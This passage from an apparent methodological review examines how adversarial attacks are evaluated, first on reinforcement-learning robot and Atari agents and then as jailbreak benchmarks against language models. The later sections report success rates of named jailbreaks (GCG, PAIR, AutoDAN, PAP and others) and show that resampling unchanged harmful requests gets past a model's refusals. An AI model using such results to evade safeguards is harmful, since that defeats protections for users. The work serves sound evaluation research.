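In the main attack table of the 2021 paper, the agent's return is lowest under the learned attacker in all eight rows. Zhang and colleagues describe these returns as noticeably lower than those under the other attacks. RS produces the second-lowest return in every row except the one for the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, where the return under MAD is slightly lower than under RS.

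| Agent | RS | Learned attacker | Lead of learned attacker | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 794 | 636 | 158 | 34 | 4.7 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 1,130 | 1,076 | 54 | 112 | 0.5 |
| Walker2d, ordinary PPO | 1,336 | 1,086 | 250 | 118 | 2.1 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 3,808 | 2,908 | 900 | 162 | 5.6 |
| Ant, ordinary PPO | 268 | −872 | 1,140 | 70 | 16.4 |
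| Ant, SA-PPO | 3,412 | 2,511 | 901 | 294 | 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO | 489 | −660 | 1,149 | 112 | 10.3 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,283 | 3,028 | 255 | 4.3 | 59 |

Six of the eight leads are still significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons. The lead on the ordinary Walker2d agent is not, since its p-value is about 0.04. On the SA-PPO agent for Hopper, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −170 to 280, so the result is a tie.

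However, the standard deviation of that Hopper agent's returns is 42 under RS and 791 under the learned attacker. If nine in ten episodes under the learned attacker had a return of 812 and the tenth had a return of 3,449, the mean and standard deviation would match the published ones. The learned attacker would then do more damage than RS in most episodes and fail badly in a few. Other distributions fit the published mean and standard deviation equally well, and distinguishing between them would require the individual episode returns.

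The learned attacker leads by more than three standard errors in 20 of the appendix's 28 combinations of task and training method. RS leads in five others, by between 1.1 and 2.6 standard errors. On these agents, the evidence for the learned attacker is much stronger than it was for the hybrid, although the learned attacker's larger search accounts for an unknown part of its lead.

### Matching clean returns, different returns under attack

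The 2020 and 2021 papers share two tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. Both use 50 episodes, and their main tables give the same budgets for these tasks. (An appendix table in the 2020 paper lists Hopper's budget as 0.05 instead of 0.075 with the same RS returns, so one of the two values is presumably a misprint.) The clean returns of the SA-PPO agents trained with the upper bound agree to within about a point, but their returns under attack differ by more than that.

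| | Hopper, 2020 | Hopper, 2021 | Walker2d, 2020 | Walker2d, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,704 ± 2 | 3,705 ± 2 | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,487 ± 61 |
| Critic attack | 3,698 ± 4 | 3,789 ± 15 | 4,572 ± 52 | 4,875 ± 30 |
| Random noise | 3,709 ± 24 | 2,710 ± 801 | 4,475 ± 49 | 4,867 ± 39 |
| MAD | 3,443 ± 467 | 2,652 ± 835 | 4,343 ± 329 | 3,668 ± 1,789 |
| RS | 1,236 ± 50 | 1,130 ± 42 | 2,168 ± 665 | 3,808 ± 138 |

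On Walker2d, the policy scored 1,640 points more under RS in 2021 than in 2020, a difference of 17 standard errors. The smallest of the eight differences under attack is 2.6 standard errors, for MAD on Walker2d.

Random noise also gave different results in the two papers, although it involves no training or tuning, so a weaker RS attack would not explain every difference. It might explain the RS result, because RS has to train a new critic for each victim, but Zhang and colleagues used the same 30 settings in both papers. A different budget is also an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have shifted the results of all three attacks in the same direction. On Walker2d, random noise and RS did less damage in 2021, while MAD did more.

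The most likely explanation is that the attacks in the two papers ran on different weights. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method for the 2021 paper, and these were probably new. The Walker2d agent in that paper scored about 4,870 under both random noise and the critic attack, nearly 400 points above its listed clean return of 4,487. That would make sense if its true clean return were also about 4,870 and the listed figure came from the older agent.

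The two papers report almost the same clean return for their ordinary PPO agents on Hopper: 3,167.6 ± 541.6 in one and 3,167 ± 542 in the other. Running the same weights on 50 new seeds would typically change the mean by about 100 points, so a match this close suggests a reused number, or the same weights run again on the same seeds. It doesn't show that the attacks in the two papers were run against the same weights.

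All of this is inference, because the papers don't identify the weights behind each column or explain the differences. The explanation also fits poorly with the SA-PPO result for Ant, where the agent scored 4,292 without an attack and 4,986 under random noise, because the 2020 paper has no PPO agent for Ant whose clean return could have been reused. A small disturbance may actually help some policies. Zhang and colleagues released pretrained agents with the 2020 paper, so a good first check would be to run those agents with no attack and with random noise.

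The difference changes the ranking of attackers. In the 2020 paper, RS beat MAD on the SA-PPO agent for Walker2d by 2,175 points, or about 21 standard errors. In the 2021 paper, MAD was ahead by 140 points, which is well within chance. Comparing the RS figure from 2020 with the learned attacker's figure from 2021 would make RS look stronger by 740 points, with a standard error of 186, whereas the 2021 figures alone put the learned attacker ahead by 900 points.

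### Repeated numbers and copied baselines

Two separate runs rarely produce the same mean and standard deviation, so repeated numbers are worth checking. In the 2020 paper's main DDPG table, the ordinary agents and the agents trained with half their steps under attack have identical clean results on all five tasks. The full results in the appendix include a clean return of 1,522 ± 831 on Ant for an agent trained under attack, which matches neither of the attack-trained agents in the main table, so a copying mistake seems likely.

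The 2021 paper also contains repeated values. One Walker2d agent has a return of 4,058 ± 1,410 both without an attack and under the critic attack, and one Ant agent has 3,469 ± 1,139 in both cases. An attack that changed nothing would produce this result if the seeds were the same, but so would a copying mistake. The paper's table of training checkpoints also gives identical returns under RS for two neighbouring checkpoints on Ant, and for two on HalfCheetah.

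Copying a whole column of results from an earlier paper can mean that the new attack was tested on different victims from the older attacks. Sun and colleagues introduced PA-AD, an attack with two parts, a "director" and an "actor". The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose how the victim's action should change. The actor then uses the victim's network to find a permitted observation that causes that change. The director only has to learn which actions to cause, and a game with 18 actions has far fewer actions than possible images.

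For simulated robots, Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with random noise, MAD, RS and the learned attacker on four ordinary PPO agents and eight agents trained to resist attacks. All 48 baseline results match the 2021 paper in both mean and standard deviation. Rerunning the attacks would not produce such exact matches. For example, RS on the SA-PPO agent for Ant has a standard deviation of 1,755, so the means of two runs on different seeds would typically differ by about 350 points. Sun and colleagues state that they used the same setting as the 2021 paper, but the exact matches indicate that they copied these baselines.

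Copying results saves a lot of computing, and the comparison is still fair if PA-AD attacked the same weights under the same code. Unless this is confirmed, the standard errors are of little use in judging how reliable the comparison is. On the ordinary Ant agent, PA-AD reduced the return to −2,580, while the learned attacker reduced it to −872. This 1,708-point gap is more than 12 standard errors. But the return under RS differed by 1,640 points between two papers whose Walker2d agents had the same clean return, so a different victim could produce a gap of similar size.

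Some of the robot results avoid this problem. Sun and colleagues also trained new agents against PA-AD, so they had to run every attack on those agents themselves.

| Agents trained against PA-AD | Learned attacker | PA-AD | Stronger attacker, and its lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,529 ± 284 | 2,521 ± 325 | Learned attacker, 992 | 61 |
| Walker2d | 3,450 ± 478 | 2,248 ± 131 | PA-AD, 1,202 | 70 |
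| HalfCheetah | 4,872 ± 79 | 3,840 ± 673 | PA-AD, 1,032 | 96 |
| Ant | 3,694 ± 188 | 2,986 ± 864 | PA-AD, 708 | 125 |

PA-AD is the stronger attack on three of the four tasks, even though these agents were trained to resist it. That training may explain why it does worse on Hopper. These are the paper's best comparisons of the two attacks on robots, but they include only one agent per task, and only PA-AD needs access to the victim's network.

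On Atari games, Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD and the learned attacker for the same number of steps. The learned attacker did hardly any damage. A RoadRunner agent scored 43,615 under it, 44,725 under random noise and 0 under PA-AD. This supports their claim that PA-AD learns faster from images, but it doesn't show how strong the learned attacker would be with more training. Excluding one near tie, PA-AD has the lowest return in 12 of the 13 combinations of game and agent type. In the near tie, a Seaquest agent averaged 2,304 under PA-AD and 2,337 under a gradient attack with momentum. The difference of 33 has a standard error of 38, even with 1,000 episodes for each attack.

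### A library that shares seeds by default

RoAd-RL, the attack-testing library by Mohan and colleagues, makes it possible to run all the attacks and defences in a comparison through the same code. It calculates the seed of each episode from an experiment seed s and the episode's index ℓ:

episode seed = (10,007 × s + ℓ) mod 2³¹

With experiment seeds 0, 1 and 2, as in the library's example, the episode seeds start at 0, 10,007 and 20,014 and increase by one with each episode. The three lists of episode seeds don't overlap unless an experiment runs more than 10,007 episodes per experiment seed. The formula doesn't include the attack, the defence or the budget, so every attack gets the same lists. It also sets a new seed for each episode, as paired runs require.

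Users can therefore subtract returns seed by seed, as long as they keep the return of every episode. Suppose each of the three experiment seeds runs 40 episodes, and the paired differences between two attacks have a standard deviation of 100 points. Over all 120 episodes, the standard error is 9.1 points and the 95% interval is ±18 points. Treating the three seed averages as the only data would typically make the interval more than twice as wide, because the multiplier from Student's t-distribution rises from 1.98 to 4.30. The wider interval is unnecessary here because the experiment seeds only group episodes of one frozen agent.

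The library's metrics include the mean return, the average over the worst episodes and the area under the curve of return against budget. None of these is an interval, so users have to compute intervals themselves. The formula gives every victim the same seeds unless the user changes s for each victim.

Experimenters have to match the perturbation norm as well as the seeds. RoAd-RL limits perturbations with the ℓ∞ norm for policies with discrete actions and with the ℓ2 norm for policies with continuous actions. Observations in Highway, a driving task, contain 25 numbers, so the same ε allows a total change up to five times as large under the ℓ∞ norm as under the ℓ2 norm. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft and observes eight numbers, the factor is 2.8. An agent with continuous actions may therefore look more robust than one with discrete actions simply because its attackers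 were limited to smaller changes.

The default PGD attack takes ten steps of ε/10, the same step size Zhang and colleagues used for their Atari attacks in 2020. Starting from the true observation, an input reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps. If the sign reverses at three of them, the input ends at 0.4ε, whereas FGSM always moves it by the full ε. So if FGSM beats PGD in a RoAd-RL experiment, the step size is the first thing to check. Rerunning PGD with steps of ε/4 would show whether FGSM still beats it.

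In both environments, Mohan and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO, soft actor-critic and deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn a value for each action. They report that some common defences hurt performance more than the attacks did, while averaging recent observations consistently worked well. These conclusions are about defences; to rank attacks from such an experiment, one would have to leave out agents that play little better than chance, since they may score higher under attack than without one.

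If a victim's return doesn't change under any attack, the victim may be robust at that budget, its actions may not depend on its observations, or the attack code may be passing the observations through unchanged. Logging the size of each perturbation and how often the victim's action changes will usually show which. The library's example already includes a budget of zero, which serves as a control with no perturbation.

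## When the fixed policy is a language model

The same comparison arises when the victim is a chatbot, or an agent that uses a language model to operate software tools. Researchers most often compare jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The outcome is usually success or failure instead of a return. The *judge* that determines the outcome may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

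| Control | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights and wrappers | Exact model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), filters and generation settings |
| Environment seeds | A common list of requests and, for agents, a saved copy of the files, accounts and web pages, restored before every run |
| Episodes | Repeated responses to the same request |
| Development and test seeds | One list of requests for tuning the attacks and another for the final test |
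| Placebo attack | The unchanged requests, with as many attempts as the attack gets |

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. In one of the paper's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples.

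Random faults in a simulated tool environment also need keys tied to events, as in Sakib's simulator. Otherwise, two runs started from the same saved copy will soon have different faults.

### What an interface leaves unfixed

An experimenter who has the weights can hash the file and run it on one machine. Many models are available only through a provider's interface, where a model can change under the same name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers. All offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. The general name "deepseek-chat" stayed in use through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

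Asking for a dated version is therefore necessary, but the provider can still change the system prompt, safety filters or request routing around the model. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let an outsider verify that the system answering requests was the one in its published safety evaluation. Both attackers should also use the same host, because Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface does not.

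Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated how often such systems change. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to models at 189 access points and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the response. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per access point per year. At that rate, a two-week experiment has about a 3% chance of encountering a change. The rate varied widely between providers, from 2.2 a year at one host to none on OpenAI's 19 access points. No provider confirmed a change, and the detection threshold was strict enough to miss small ones.

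Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same request at temperature zero. The server batches requests from many users, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. One changed token can alter the rest of the response. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes software routines that return the same result whatever the batch, but an outside experimenter can't install them on a provider's servers.

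Interleaving the attackers protects the comparison from most changes the provider makes during the experiment. For each request, the experimenter runs both attackers within minutes of each other, in random order. Suppose two equally strong attackers, A and B, succeed 30% of the time until the provider updates a filter, and 20% afterwards. If A finishes before the update and B starts after it, A appears 10 points stronger. If they are interleaved and the update comes halfway through, both average 25%.

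To check whether anything changed, the experimenter repeats a fixed block of requests, called a reference run, at the start, every day and at the end, and compares the results. Running Chauvin and colleagues' test hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the access points they could reach on one large gateway returned the probabilities it needs. The test sends the request "x", so it would also miss a new filter for harmful requests. The block should therefore include attacked requests. If the reference results shift, the experimenter can analyse the periods before and after separately. Separate analysis matters most when an update blocks only one of the attackers, because interleaving can't correct for that.

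### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The usual measure of strength is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. When an attack gets K attempts per request, most papers count a request as a success if the judge accepts at least one of the K responses. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

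If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 92% for 50. A paper could report any of these as the success rate of the same attack.

The number of attempts can also change which attack ranks first. Suppose attack A always succeeds on 20% of requests and never on the others, while attack B has a 5% chance on every attempt at every request. With one attempt, A leads by 20% to 5%. B overtakes it at the fifth attempt, and with 50 attempts B leads by 92% to 20%. Both rankings are correct, so the report should plot the success rate against K. If the experimenter has stored N responses to a request and c of them succeeded, the share of groups of K that contain at least one success is

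1 − C(N − c, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over requests gives the whole curve up to K = N without any new responses.

Two success rates are comparable if they come from the same victim and settings, the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same rule for combining the results of those attempts, and if the judge makes the same errors on both. The number of attempts can differ, like any other part of the budget, when the claim is about the resources an attack uses.

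The rule for combining results across an attack's variants is easy to overlook because papers use the same name for different rules. "Top-1" means the share of requests on which any variant succeeds in some papers, and the success rate of the single best variant over all requests in others. If an attack has ten variants and each succeeds on a different tenth of the requests, its rate is 100% under the first rule and 10% under the second.

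### The case against many published comparisons

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many published success rates can't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, what requests the claim covers and what the attacker may do. To compare two success rates, the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates must be valid estimates of those probabilities. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, where a higher two-year survival rate with a treatment than three-year survival rate without it wouldn't show that the treatment is better.

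Their main example of such a mismatch is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an established one, GCG. The new attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and GCG had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. GCG had produced 500 candidate prompts per request as it ran, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest letting it use 392 of them. This would equalise the number of responses, but not the computation or access each attack needs.

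They then tested whether the generation settings varied by the new attack made the model more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On one model with 13 billion parameters, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others. This barely changes the average success rate for a single response but greatly increases the rate of at least one success in 49.

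This makes repeated sampling of the unchanged requests an important baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each allowed about 50 attempts, with a baseline of one attempt at the unchanged request. On Llama 2 7B, their best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests unchanged, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the 5-point gap is uninformative, but most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier study scored below 60%. Some of those jailbreaks may have added nothing beyond the extra attempts.

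The second condition can fail because of the requests. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which they considered violations of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests against the policy and found only one where complying would clearly violate it. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, and sampling more responses doesn't make it stronger.

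### When the judge's errors differ

The judge can also make two equal victims look different. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the true success rate is 50% on both of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates average 46% on one and 60% on the other. Error rates that fit these figures are:

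| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes accepted (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly accepted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The same thing can happen with two attackers and one victim, because different attacks produce different kinds of responses. An attack that often makes the victim write fluent nonsense will benefit from a judge that mistakes nonsense for compliance. Using the same judge for both attackers therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

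People can estimate the error rates by labeling a random sample of responses to each attacker, without knowing which attack produced each response. Solving the formula for α then gives a corrected rate, (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which is 50% for both systems here. But dividing by 0.6 makes the standard error 1.67 times as large, before adding the uncertainty in the error rates.

Multiple attempts make false positives more serious. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 39% of requests after 50 attempts at each.

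### Eight attacks and three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests, and scored the results with three judges. The first judge accepted any response without a listed refusal phrase. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, instructed to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing each response was. Each rate in the table is an average over the three attacked models, so it covers 150 cases.

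| Attack | Candidate responses per request | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
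| ICA | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unchanged requests | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack ranks first under two judges and last under the third, where it does worse than the unchanged requests. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. The judges also can't be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. DeepInception never succeeds under the classifier but ranks second under the Qwen3 judge.

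PAP ranks first under the Qwen3 judge, but Qwen3-30B also helped construct that attack and may favour responses to its own prompts. Nobody has checked this judge against human labels in this setting. The attacks also differ in the number of candidate responses per request, so no column ranks them on equal terms.

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues kept the Qwen3 judge but changed the number of attempts on Vicuna. Rewriting had led DeepInception by 64% to 32%. When they allowed DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut Rewriting from five searches of up to five rounds to a single search, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. If the two attacks' results are treated as independent, each gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so the choice of 50 requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer responses from that of fewer searches.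 Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full runs or claim statistical significance.

They also sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under the refusal-phrase judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. No attack in the main experiment had exceeded 30% on this model under the Qwen3 judge, though each had far fewer than 100 attempts. False positives could account for some of the 50%. If the judge scored every response, wrongly accepting 0.7% of them would be enough to produce a 50% success rate. One of the researchers put the rate at about 42% after an informal reading, which suggests that many of the successes were real.

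### Errors clustered by request

One hundred responses to each of 50 requests give less information than 5,000 independent observations would. Some requests almost always succeed and others almost never do, so the first few responses to a request already indicate what the rest will be. The variance formula for victims and seeds applies, with requests as the victims and responses as the seeds, so more responses per request reduce only the within-request part of the variance. In an example from Miller, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one response per question to four halves the variance, but no number of responses can remove more than two-thirds of it.

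A *clustered* standard error accounts for this. When every request has the same number of responses, the experimenter can compute it from the request averages, as with repeated runs on one environment seed. In this invented example, two attackers make ten attempts at each of eight requests.

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes under A | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
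| Successes under B | 8 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| Difference in rate (points) | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Treating A's 80 attempts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/80), or 5.5 points. The eight request averages have a standard deviation of 39.6 points, so the clustered standard error is 39.6/√8, or 14.0 points. The first calculation therefore understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.5.

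The paired analysis used for environment seeds also works for requests when estimating the difference between the attackers. The eight per-request differences have a standard deviation of 15.1 points, which gives a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from about −3 to 23 points. Treating all 160 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 7.5 points. That is too large here because ignoring the pairing raises the standard error by more than ignoring the clustering lowers it.

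More attempts per request would make the estimate of the difference more precise but would barely improve the estimate of A's own rate, because variation within requests accounts for almost all the variance of the eight differences but only about 7% of the variance of A's eight averages. Eight requests are enough to estimate these shares only roughly, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern in a large set of model comparisons. When two models were paired by question, the noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

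The same table gives a different result if an attack counts as successful when at least one of ten attempts works. A and B then each succeed on six of the eight requests, so the 10-point lead in success rate per attempt becomes a tie.

Requests can also form clusters. If the list contains five paraphrases of each request, the experimenter should average or resample over the original requests, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. For agents, tasks that start from the same saved mailbox may succeed or fail together, and the mailbox is then the cluster. Miller found that clustering by shared text passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.
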